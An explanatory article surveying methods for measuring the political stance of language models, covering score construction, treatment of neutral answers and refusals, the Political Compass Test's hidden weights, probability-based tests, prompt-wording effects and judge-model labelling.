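# Measuring the political stance of language models across many issues

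## What a stance score is

A stance score is a number that summarises which side a language model takes on political questions. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many people now ask them about politics, so researchers, companies and journalists put political questions to the models and report where the answers fall, often as a single point between left and right. For example, *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) scores answers about American politics as -1 if left-wing, 0 if neutral and +1 if right-wing, then takes the average.

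That average is easy to confuse with related ideas, including stance and lean. A stance is the position that an answer expresses on one issue: for, against or neutral. It need not be left-wing or right-wing. When Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputes in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, all nine sided with Greece against Turkey over the Aegean islands, a position with no obvious place on a left-right line. A lean is a stance classified as left or right in the politics of a specified country. For example, "Raise the minimum wage" is a stance, and calling it left-wing is a further claim about the politics of a country such as the United States.

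Ideology is a pattern across many issues. In *China's Ideological Spectrum*, Pan and Xu (2018) follow the political scientist Philip Converse and define it by how preferences are arranged and how well that arrangement predicts a person's views. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) apply this idea strictly to language models and conclude that a model has no position on the scale if it agrees with both a statement and its political opposite, however partisan each answer looks alone.

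In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use "ideology" to mean fairly stable patterns in the positions a model expresses when people question it repeatedly, and they make no claim about its beliefs. Political scientists treat legislators in much the same way when they infer a position from a voting record without knowing what the legislator privately thinks. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that this comparison is limited because a model's answers depend heavily on the wording of the request and on any role it has to play, so a measured ideology belongs to a model under particular instructions. A model's description of itself is not enough to establish its ideology either. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves near the centre, but their answers to individual propositions were left-libertarian.

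"Bias" is the hardest of these words to define, because it implies a departure from a neutral point that somebody has to specify. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term for that reason. Chen and colleagues use it to mean only a systematic tendency, without implying criticism. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that constantly volunteered moderate opinions would do badly on it but still have a stance score near zero.

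The neutral point can differ between issues even within one study. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scored answers from 0 to 10 and set the targets before collecting any data. The target for abortion was 4 to 6, the middle of the scale, but the target for climate change was 10, which matches the scientific consensus.

Factual accuracy is also separate from stance. OpenAI notes that an answer can favour one side through its selection of facts even when every fact is correct, and Alali and colleagues observe that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a claim about what ought to happen. But questions of fact and value are not always easy to separate. When Alali and colleagues asked models whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, five answered yes and four no, and that disagreement could be about evidence as much as values.

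### From an issue to a number

Test designers first choose which issues to include, such as the minimum wage. If models lean one way on most of those issues, the overall result will lean that way too. The designers then turn each issue into an item, which is a single question or statement. "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "A higher minimum wage destroys jobs" concern the same issue, but a model could agree with both without contradicting itself.

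Researchers put the item into a prompt, which is the full text the model receives. The prompt may ask for an opinion, a rating from 1 to 5 or a blog post. Faulborn and colleagues used three versions of each of 89 statements: the original, a rewording and a political opposite. They combined each version with ten openings, including a plain request for an opinion, a request to judge the statement's truth, and no opening. This produced thirty prompts per statement.

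A model might not answer the same prompt the same way twice, because it picks its words partly at random. Researchers can account for this with repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt several times and counting the different answers. Faulborn and colleagues sent each prompt three times to each of 11 models and collected 88,110 answers. Aldahoul and colleagues instead set the randomness to zero, which makes the answers almost perfectly repeatable. But with this setting, a model that would otherwise argue for one side six times in ten can look the same as one that always argues for that side.

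Each answer now needs a label. In a questionnaire with fixed options, such as the Political Compass Test, the chosen option is the label. For thousands of free-text answers, researchers usually use a judge model, a second language model with written instructions for classifying the answers. Alali and colleagues checked 60 such labels by hand and found 58 correct. Timoneda used two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed in 93.9 percent of cases. Agreement with a human coder was looser, with 78 percent of answers falling within one point on the 0-to-10 scale. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) takes the median of three judges, which guards against a mistake by one judge but not against a mistake that all three share.

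Combining answers into a topic score requires choosing whether to give equal weight to each issue or to each answer. Suppose a topic contains two issues, one with ten answers averaging -0.30 and one with thirty answers averaging +0.10. Averaging the two issue scores gives a topic score of -0.10. Pooling all forty answers gives zero, because the second issue counts three times as much as the first. The same choice applies when combining topic scores into an overall score, and any average can hide opposing stances on different issues.

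Scores can also measure change. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. Chen and colleagues scored two models before and after fine-tuning them on 1,000 partisan replies. Each model's shift is the difference between its two scores, so it can range from -2 to +2.

### What to do with neutral answers

Suppose a model gives ten answers on one issue: 5 left, 3 neutral and 2 right. If L, N and R are the three counts, the score is (R - L) / (L + N + R), which here is -3/10. Handling the neutral answers differently changes the score a lot.

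| Treatment of the 3 neutral answers | Left | Neutral | Right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them as neutral | 5 | 3 | 2 | -0.30 |
| Drop them | 5 | – | 2 | -0.43 |
| Two-label judge calls them left | 8 | – | 2 | -0.60 |
| Two-label judge calls them right | 5 | – | 5 | 0.00 |

The model's behavior is the same in every row. A judge with only two labels is the worst case, because how it labels balanced text can double the measured lean or reduce it to zero.

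Dropping neutral answers is a more defensible choice. In *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) describe the same dispute over party manifestos, where researchers sort sentences into left, right and other. If 100 of a manifesto's 200 sentences are right-wing and none is left-wing, the standard index gives 50. Adding 50 sentences about something else lowers the score to 40, as though the party had moved left. Lowe and colleagues conclude that a party's position should depend only on its numbers of left-wing and right-wing sentences.

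The argument does not apply well to language models, because an extra manifesto sentence is usually about another subject, whereas a neutral answer on the minimum wage is still about the minimum wage. A model that gives 3 left answers and 7 neutral ones also scores -0.30, but dropping the neutral answers changes its score to -1.00, the same as a model that gives only left answers. It is better to keep the neutral answers and publish their share too. Anyone who prefers the other score can then divide by the share of answers that were not neutral. In the earlier example, -0.30 divided by 0.7 gives -0.43 again.

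Faulborn and colleagues keep neutral answers in the denominator but discard answers unrelated to the statement. For left-wing statements, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree. They do the same for right-wing statements, then subtract the left figure from the right and halve the result. A model that agrees with everything gets 1 on both sides and a total of zero, so a general tendency to agree isn't counted as a political lean. They also discard every answer that their classifier labels with less than 0.9 confidence, which removes about a third of the data. If hedged answers are harder to classify, this step removes a disproportionate share of neutral answers before the score is calculated.

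A score of zero can come from balanced answers, from partisan answers that cancel out, or from noise. *Navigating the digital spectrum* starts from the hypothesis that the smallest models often score near zero because they respond only weakly to the content of the question, not because they are centrist.

### What to do with refusals

If the model also refuses ten times, dropping the refusals leaves the score at -0.30. Counting them as neutral halves the score to -0.15, so the model looks more moderate because it answered less often. Reporting them separately, as "-0.30 among answers, with a refusal rate of 50 percent", shows both the stance of the answers and how often the model refused.

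Timoneda's experiment shows how much a single average score can hide. Scripted users revealed a political identity in conversation and then asked six AI systems whether abortion should be legal. GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time, and the other five refused between 76 and 100 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model looks moderate if each refusal counts as a 5, the midpoint. When it answered, its average ranged from 0.09, close to a total ban, for strongly conservative users to 8.21 for others. Timoneda points out that a system that refuses everyone, one that gives everyone a balanced answer and one that agrees with whoever is asking could all have a mean of 5.

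Models can also refuse prompts about some groups more often than others, and dropping the refusals then removes the difference a test is meant to detect. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for social rather than political bias. On one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a gap that disappeared when refusals were filtered out. Including the refusals was also misleading. A dictionary of biased words flagged almost nothing in polite refusals, so the group that the model refused more often appeared to be treated better. The paper recommends reporting each group's refusal rate beside its scores. Errors in counting refusals can also distort the comparison. On the second set of prompts, a filter that missed the curly apostrophe in "can't" overlooked twenty refusals, which reduced the measured ratio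 between the groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

Researchers have not agreed on how to distinguish a refusal from a neutral answer. Timoneda counts an answer that lays out both sides and endorses neither as a refusal, but under Chen and colleagues' three labels, the same answer can only be neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, labels neutral answers and refusals separately, and found that only 0.9 percent of 146,350 pieces of writing were refusals. That figure is hardly comparable with Timoneda's because both the task and the definition differ. Refusal counts also depend on whether a study retries prompts. *Framing the Narrative* resubmitted failed prompts up to five more times before excluding them, which replaces some first refusals with later answers.

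### Which answer counts as left

Direction coding means deciding which answer to an item counts as left and which as right. Coders can disagree about this, even though it often looks too obvious to explain. Faulborn and colleagues had two people code their statements independently, and the agreement was good but not complete, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

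The manifesto scheme that Lowe and colleagues discuss codes support for protectionism as left and opposition to it as right, which fits how parties in many countries lined up after 1945. But Kafura and Dong (2025), in *Most Americans Think the United States Should Pursue Global Free Trade*, report that 74 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans favoured global free trade in April 2025, up from 43 and 20 percent a year earlier. A model that endorses free trade is therefore right-wing by the manifesto convention and left-wing by the preferences of current American partisans, so a researcher has to choose one and say which. *The Left-Right Ideology*, a project of the Mannheim research centre MZES, makes the more general criticism that party competition keeps changing what left and right mean, while the standard manifesto index holds their meaning fixed.

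Positions that go together in one country can separate in another. Pan and Xu found that Chinese respondents who prefer authoritarian rule also tend to favour state intervention in the economy and traditional social values, while supporters of democracy tend to favour markets. An American scoring key would place the first group on the left on economics and on the right on nearly everything else. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) avoids this problem by coding positions as those of the ruling party or the opposition in each country. This method works better across countries, but a change of government can reverse the coding.

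Reversing an issue's left-right code flips the sign of its score, so -0.30 becomes +0.30. In a topic that averages five issues equally, that flip moves the topic score by 0.12. The change can reach 0.40 if the model always takes the same side on that issue. The simplest protection is to record stances first, as for or against, and keep the left-right key in a separate table labeled with a country and date. Anyone who disputes the key can then recalculate the score without querying the model again.

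## Questionnaires with fixed answers

The simplest way to get a stance score is to give a language model a questionnaire written for people. The model picks one of the listed answers to each statement, and a scoring rule converts its answers into a political position. This needs no judge model to interpret free text. But the questionnaire's writers have already decided which issues count, how much each one counts and which answers are possible, and the model's answers may depend on the format as well as the political content.

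### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is a public web quiz that dates from 2001 and has hardly changed since. It has 62 one-sentence propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree". There is no neutral option, so a model that would normally set out both sides has to pick one. The website converts each answer into points and adds them up on two axes, an economic one from left (-10) to right (+10) and a social one from libertarian (-10) to authoritarian (+10).

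The website doesn't publish the weights. *Navigating the digital spectrum* recovered them by submitting 372 randomly completed answer sheets and fitting a linear formula to the coordinates the website returned. On 50 sheets held back as a check, the formula was typically off by about 0.003 points. It assigns 18 propositions to the economic axis and 43 to the social axis. These 61 include "Astrology accurately explains many things." The remaining proposition, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, has no effect on the result.

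Because the economic axis has fewer items, each one weighs more. Switching an economic item from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social item moves the social coordinate by 0.47 points. The economic coordinate is therefore noisier. If a respondent answered at random, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average result) would be about 2.0 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A single run that puts a model at -2 on the economic axis is therefore weak evidence of the model's economic stance.

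The six topics also have very different numbers of propositions, as Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, list them:

| Topic | Propositions | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Personal social values | 18 | 29% |
| The economy | 14 | 23% |
| Wider society | 12 | 19% |
| Your country and the world | 7 | 11% |
| Sex | 6 | 10% |
| Religion | 5 | 8% |

The weights don't correct for this. Social items range only from 0.36 to 0.57 points, which is far too narrow to offset a ratio of 18 to 5. If all the propositions on personal values and religion counted on the social axis at the average weight, going from the most libertarian to the most authoritarian answers would move a model 8.5 points on personal values but only 2.4 on religion. A company could completely change how its model answers questions about religion and move it only a little on the chart.

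The topic headings don't match the axes either. The economy section has 14 propositions and the economic axis has 18, so at least four of the propositions on that axis come from other sections. Anyone who wants a score for the economy as a topic has to compute it from the individual answers.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* points out that nobody has shown the centre of the chart, (0, 0), to be the average position of any public. It also notes that some of the disputes of 2001 have since faded and that newer ones are missing from the test. Faulborn and colleagues add that the test comes with little documentation of how its makers developed the propositions or tested them on people, and that some of the wording steers respondents towards an answer.

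### Survey questions as an alternative

Professional surveys avoid some of these problems because specialists write and pretest the questions. The surveys also come with answers from real people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. OpinionQA measures how close a model's answers are to those of the American public or of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. It doesn't place the model between left and right, so nobody has to decide which answers are left-wing.

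Santurkar and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's answers with that of a group of people. For the people, they use the share of the group choosing each option. For the model, they take the probability that it writes each answer letter next, then rescale those probabilities to add up to 1. They leave out the "refused" option and compare refusals separately.

They then calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This is the smallest amount of "moving" that would turn one into the other, counting both the share of answers moved and the number of steps along the scale. If W is this distance on one question and N is the number of options, the alignment on that question is

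1 - W / (N - 1)

and the overall score is the average across questions. A score of 1 means identical distributions. Zero means that everyone in the group chose one end of the scale while the model put all its probability on the other.

For example, suppose a group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent over four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all", while the model's split is 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. The Wasserstein distance W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, which are 40, 70 and 90 percent for the group and 70, 90 and 100 percent for the model. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so W is 0.6 and the alignment is 1 - 0.6/3 = 0.80. This measure gives partial credit for close answers, whereas a simple count of matching answers would treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally wrong when people said "a great deal".

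In the 2023 results, the answers of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 were closer to those of liberals (a score of 0.721) than to those of very conservative respondents (0.661). But ada, a much smaller and less capable OpenAI model that was not trained on human feedback, was closer than text-davinci-003 to both groups, scoring 0.798 with liberals and 0.811 with the very conservative.

The formula helps explain this odd-looking result, because it can give a higher score to a model that spreads its probability across the options than to one that concentrates on a single answer. Suppose half the public picks each extreme on a question with four options. A model that puts all its probability on one extreme gets an alignment of 0.50, while a model that spreads its probability evenly, as it might if it hadn't understood the question, gets 0.83. Text-davinci-003 tended to concentrate on one answer, for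 instance giving Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. The score is therefore more informative for comparing how closely one model matches different groups than for ranking models. Even the comparison between groups can change with the subject, since generally liberal models gave conservative answers on religion.

Faulborn and colleagues kept the left-right scale but took statements from the World Values Survey, a decades-old survey of social and political attitudes across countries. To score a model, they subtract its net agreement (agreement minus disagreement) with left-wing statements from its net agreement with right-wing ones, then divide by two. Suppose a model agrees with left-wing statements 70 percent of the time and disagrees 10 percent of the time, for a net agreement of 0.60. It agrees with right-wing statements 30 percent of the time and disagrees 50 percent of the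 time, for a net agreement of -0.20. Its score is (-0.20 - 0.60) / 2 = -0.40, a left lean. The researchers calculate separate scores for economic and cultural statements.

They also ran the Political Compass propositions through the same procedure, so only the statements differed. The 11 models ranked similarly but not identically on the two sets. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.71 on the economic dimension and 0.60 on the cultural one. Ignoring ties, 0.60 means that about four out of five pairs of models were in the same order on both sets. GPT-3.5 in particular looked more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey.

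The wording of an item can decide whether a model's answer counts as left-wing or right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who can work but refuse to shouldn't expect support from society, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, which counts as left-wing. A questionnaire with only one of these items would record a clear lean.

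The scores remained unstable with the survey statements. Faulborn and colleagues found that one Llama 2 model without chat training looked moderately left-wing when they asked for its "opinion" and strongly right-wing when they asked it to "please respond". The scores of models trained to follow instructions varied less.

### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Using probabilities, as OpinionQA does, could avoid some of this instability. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers with access to these numbers can compare the probabilities of the possible answers directly, without having the model write one.

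Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, built a test on this principle. Each item has a neutral opening and three possible continuations. Two take opposite political positions, adapted mostly from party manifestos, and the third is grammatical but unrelated to the subject. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each continuation, adjust for length so that short sentences have no advantage, and count the most probable one as the model's choice.

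There are 1,004 items about American politics and 1,009 about South Korean politics. Each is also translated into the other country's language, for a total of 4,026. The items cover four economic categories (market economy, trade and energy, labour, and the welfare state) and four sociocultural ones (law and order, gender and minorities, international relations, and defence). Here too, the number of items varies by category. Categories in which the national legislature passes a smaller share of bills get more items, because Kim and colleagues treat legislative deadlock as a sign of political conflict. An overall score therefore gives extra weight to the most disputed subjects.

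The position score is the share of items on which the right-wing or conservative continuation is more probable, minus the share on which the left-wing or progressive one is. If the left-wing continuation is more probable on 60 percent of items and the right-wing one on 40 percent, the score is 0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2. The unrelated continuation is a check on competence. If a model rates it as more probable on 20 percent of items, the model's language score is 80. The researchers multiply this by a neutrality score, which is 1 minus the absolute value of the position score, so that a model doesn't get full marks for balance just because it can't tell the options apart.

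All 38 models that Kim and colleagues tested leaned left on American content, with economic scores from -0.36 to -0.03 and sociocultural scores from -0.23 to -0.05. On South Korean content the models clustered around zero, with economic scores from -0.15 to 0.16. This was partly because a right lean on the market economy (0.18 on average) offset a left lean on labour (-0.16). The models scored further left on the South Korean items in English than in Korean, and their scores on the American items moved closer to zero in Korean. Kim and colleagues had checked every translation for meaning and tone, so poor translation is unlikely to explain the whole shift.

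Probability scoring removes the randomness of generated text and rules out refusals, because the model never writes an answer. Its main weakness, for the same reason, is that the scores may not reflect what the model would write. Suppose a model gives a 90 percent probability to beginning with a disclaimer, 8 percent to "disagree" and 2 percent to "agree". Santurkar and colleagues and *Navigating the digital spectrum* count only the listed options and rescale their probabilities, which here would give 80 percent disagreement. A user of the same model would nearly always see the disclaimer.

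*Polar*'s position score also records only which continuation is more probable on each item, not by how much. A model that makes the left-wing continuation very slightly more probable on every item gets -1, the same as a model that overwhelmingly favours it. And a continuation could be more probable because its phrasing is more familiar, whatever its politics. The method needs access to the probabilities, which Kim and colleagues say limits it to models with publicly available weights. It can't test commercial systems that show only their finished text, which include most of the chatbots people use.

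### Forced and unforced answers

By early 2024, twelve published studies had given language models the Political Compass Test, and ten of them had used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four answers. To test the effect of such prompts, Röttger and colleagues gave the test's propositions to ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the four options but no instruction to choose one.

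Most of the models didn't choose one of the fixed answers. Three of the four GPT versions gave no valid answer to any of the 62 propositions, and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8 percent of them. Of the 100 invalid responses the researchers read, only 6 were outright refusals, while 63 presented arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side. Forcing a choice therefore mostly replaces balanced text, which a stance score with a neutral label would have counted as zero.

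Next they made the prompts more forceful in stages, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly gave valid answers, at least 80.6 percent of the time, but GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering once the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A prompt that works on one model can therefore produce too few answers to score on another.

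The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on each proposition. They still required a clear stance, so the main difference was the format. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model ever changed in the opposite direction. About two-thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic items went from left to right, and 85 percent of its changes on social items went from authoritarian to libertarian.

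These were models from 2023, and Röttger and colleagues thought it plausible that later ones would be steadier. *Navigating the digital spectrum* revisited the question in September 2026 with eight newer open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. In one version of the test, the researchers read the probabilities of the four answers immediately. In another, which worked like ordinary chat, the model wrote a reply in English and then chose the option that matched it. The chat version gave positions 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian, but only 12 prompts per model were exactly comparable, and the uncertainty ranges included zero.

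The study had much more data on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies. With reasoning on, the Qwen models' results varied less from prompt to prompt, covering about half as much area on the chart. They also moved 0.33 points to the left on economics, so the more consistent results were not just a more precise estimate of the same position. The reasoning runs also used different randomness settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

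### Wording, language and fine-tuning

Small changes in wording can affect results as much as the answer format does. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the question that introduces each proposition, all with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9), with the economic coordinate first, when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, and (-3.2, -4.4) when told to "state" its opinion. The two most distant results were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for the 2020 election. GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other across the ten versions on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14.

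People's survey answers also depend on wording, but Röttger and colleagues consider the instability in language models much more extreme. Both models still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart throughout, so the wording changed only how far they leaned in that direction.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) looked for other causes of shifts in models' scores. It tested four small open models, varying the same ten wordings along with three technical settings that control how a model selects its words. Only one setting had a significant effect, and only for one model.

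*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports that in the larger models, lowering the randomness left the total variation roughly the same, but more of it came from differences between prompts. A model that gives the same answer every time to one prompt can therefore still change its answer when somebody rephrases the question.

Kamal and colleagues then fine-tuned the models using eight datasets and gave them the test again. There were two datasets for each of four tasks: classification, conversation, question answering and summarising. One of each pair was full of political text and the other was supposed to be politically neutral. This produced 2,693 completed tests, including those from the original models.

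Training on neutral material changed the models' scores, which shouldn't happen if the test measures political views. Across 16 combinations of model and task, neutral training significantly changed the social score in 15, compared with 13 for political training. Each kind of training changed the economic score in 11. A similar quiz, 8 Values, also gave different scores after fine-tuning.

These counts of significant changes show that a change in score after political training is not enough to prove that the political content caused it. An experiment also needs a comparison model with the same amount of neutral training. The counts don't measure the size or direction of the changes, which may differ between the two kinds of training.

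*Navigating the digital spectrum* is the widest test of these influences. Trying every combination of language, instruction, introduction and answer format would have taken millions of runs per model, so the study sampled 300 combinations that covered each factor evenly and posed all 62 propositions under each combination. Language was among the strongest influences, often moving a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points across the 14 languages. Widely spoken languages such as French and German caused no less movement than Slovenian or Bulgarian. Storing the models at lower numerical precision, a common way to save memory, made little difference to the larger ones.

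Models that the researchers told to play a political role usually kept the same relative positions in every language. The researchers therefore interpret the differences between languages mainly as measurement drift, and don't think a model has a separate French or Slovenian ideology.

### Option order and the tendency to agree

A model may favour an answer because of where that answer appears in the list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested this by reversing the response scale for half of its samples. After the researchers converted the answers back to a common scale from 0 to 1, the average answer differed by about 0.20 between the two orders, which is almost a whole step on a five-point scale. The model had only about 3.5 billion parameters, and the researchers suspect that its small size contributed to the difference.

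Evidence from larger models at least partly supports that suspicion. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take the Political Compass Test while playing fictional people, and reordered the options as a check. The average social coordinate shifted by 1.27 points for Mistral 7B but by 0.05 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Another Llama model of the same size shifted by 0.24, however, so size alone doesn't guarantee stability.

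Order effects are easy to cancel. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* uses the reversed order for half the samples. *Navigating the digital spectrum* reverses the answers, the letters or numbers that label them, both, or neither, and averages over these four arrangements. A model that always picks the first option, or always picks "A", then gets an average score of zero.

Without this correction, a model that always chooses the first option scores zero on the economic axis but 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis. The difference comes from the wording of the propositions. Agreement counts as left on nine economic items and right on the other nine, so constant answers cancel out, whereas the 43 social items split 12 to 31 and constant answers move the score away from the centre.

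As a side effect of the correction, a model that ignores the propositions now looks like a centrist. The study distinguishes such a model from one with moderate views by looking at individual answers. For Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, exactly half of the preferred answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, as they would by chance. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the share was 71 percent on economic items and 70 percent on social ones. The small model therefore landed near the centre because its answers were inconsistent, not because they were moderate.

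Reversing the options doesn't remove acquiescence, survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Acquiescence could explain why the models Röttger and colleagues tested agreed more in multiple choice than in free text, but a tendency to disagree in free text would produce the same pattern.

Test designers can't assume that the bias always runs towards agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put more than 37,975 variations of yes-or-no questions to language models in English, German and Polish. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to lean towards "yes". The questions were about classifying legal texts, so the result may not carry over to political opinions. But the 2026 paper found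 that current models, including reasoning models, can still have extreme preferences for one answer.

The prompt can also create agreement. One of the introductions in *Navigating the digital spectrum* instructed the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In the chat version of the test, this raised average agreement by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale for a proposition about racial superiority and by 1.20 steps for one about astrology. Because the instruction increased agreement with such unrelated claims, the resulting shift on the social axis is hard to read as a change in political outlook.

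*Framing the Narrative* recodes its five-point answers so that a high number always means the same political direction. This makes the items comparable, but it doesn't cancel acquiescence unless agreeing is the left-wing answer as often as the right-wing one. The study therefore also collects free-text answers. Faulborn and colleagues address acquiescence more directly by including reversed statements, so that agreement with both versions cancels out.

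### Why researchers still use these tests

Fixed answers take little computation to collect and score. Bernardelle and colleagues collected more than 260 million responses by having seven models answer the 62 propositions as each of 200,000 fictional people. They say that free text would have made a study of this size computationally impractical. With fixed answers, researchers can also repeat a test under hundreds of wordings and orders, which is the best available protection against the problems above.

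An unchanging questionnaire is also useful for tracking models over time. The television producer Maxim Lott runs Tracking AI, a website that gives chatbots the Political Compass Test every day. He argues that the test makes comparisons easy because its propositions have stayed the same for decades. His prompt is also public.

But the way he handles refusals complicates the comparison. If a chatbot refuses a question, the site repeats it ten times. If the chatbot never answers, the site marks the refusal but scores the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day. So if a company retrains a chatbot to decline political questions, the chart could still show its old position.

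There is also evidence that larger models respond to the content of the propositions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had an economic coordinate of -2.73 with no assigned role. The coordinate moved to +6.94 when the researchers told the model to answer as a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and to -7.42 when they told it to answer as a Marxist. A model that only preferred certain letters or positions in the list couldn't shift its answers this way.

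The strongest argument for these tests is that they tend to agree on which way a model leans. Bernardelle and colleagues defend their choice of the Political Compass partly by citing David Rozado's 2024 finding that models lean the same way across various political questionnaires. The studies discussed here mostly fit that pattern. The larger models in *Navigating the digital spectrum* were left-libertarian on average over 300 test conditions, Faulborn and colleagues found no clearly right-wing model with either set of statements, and every model in *Polar* leaned left on American content. These results suggest that many language models lean left when they have to choose between fixed answers to questions from American or western European politics.

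How far the models lean is much less certain, and *Polar*'s South Korean results show that the direction of the lean may differ in another country. Agreement between the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them share the same format. Averaging over many wordings and option orders cancels errors that differ from prompt to prompt, but not an effect common to all forced choices, such as the one that led GPT-3.5 to agree with 19 propositions in multiple choice but argue against them in a blog post.

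## Written answers classified for stance

Researchers can avoid forced choices by asking a model to write a text, such as an essay or blog post, and then classifying its stance. The model can argue for one side, cover both or refuse, as it could with an ordinary user. But a judge model usually has to label the texts, and its mistakes affect the stance score.

### Requests from real conversations

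*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026) is the largest set of prompts for this purpose. It combines 212 political issues, three framings of each issue and 3,916 templates, giving 2,490,576 prompts in English. A template is a reusable request, such as "write a blog about", with a gap for the issue. Both the issues and the templates come from messages people sent to chatbots.

The researchers began with the opening messages of 1.77 million conversations from five existing collections. They kept the English ones, removed obviously irrelevant material such as programming questions, and had GPT-4 pick out the messages related to politics, which left about 32,100. GPT-4 was right on 94.7 percent of 1,000 messages that two people had labelled.

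A clustering program then grouped messages with similar meanings. It put 61 percent of them into 396 clusters of at least 15 messages and left out the rest, so it excluded issues that few users raised. The researchers discarded nearly half of the clusters, mostly spam, very toxic requests, and groups of messages that shared a format but not a subject. They wrote one issue for each of the remaining 212 clusters.

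Every issue has a neutral framing, such as "the legalization of marijuana". Adding "being a good idea" or "being a bad idea" produces the positive and negative framings. The list of issues reflects what chatbot users wrote about, which differs from any country's political agenda. It includes 15 historical events, such as the Yugoslav Wars, and 25 crimes or hateful ideologies on which few people would want a model to be neutral.

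For the templates, GPT-4 picked out about 8,700 requests for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the subject of each request with a placeholder and deleted words that favoured a side, but kept the user's spelling. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about any issue. More than half of the templates needed edits beyond replacing the subject, so they are close to real requests but often not identical.

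The researchers tested each model on 636,000 prompts, made from 1,000 of the templates. They later found that 250 templates and one answer per prompt would have given nearly the same result for each issue.

### From text to label

Each answer gets one of six labels: only pro, mostly pro, neutral or ambivalent, mostly con, only con, or refusal. "Pro" means in favour of the issue as worded. An answer that mentions the opposing view at all can't be "only pro". It is "mostly pro" if about 90 percent of it supports the issue and the rest is a short caveat.

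To choose a judge, two of the researchers labelled 500 answers independently and disagreed on only 14. They then tried 13 language models, each with eight versions of the instructions, and compared them by macro F1. This measure of accuracy gives each label equal weight, however rare, and equals 1 for a perfect judge. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters scored highest, at 0.77. With its worst instructions, the same model scored 0.62, so an accuracy figure applies only to one judge with one set of instructions.

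Most of Llama's mistakes came from confusing "only" with "mostly", and merging those labels raised its score to 0.88. It put just 3 of 347 one-sided texts on the opposite side. It did much worse on the 93 texts that people had called neutral, labelling 54 as neutral, 17 as pro and 22 as con.

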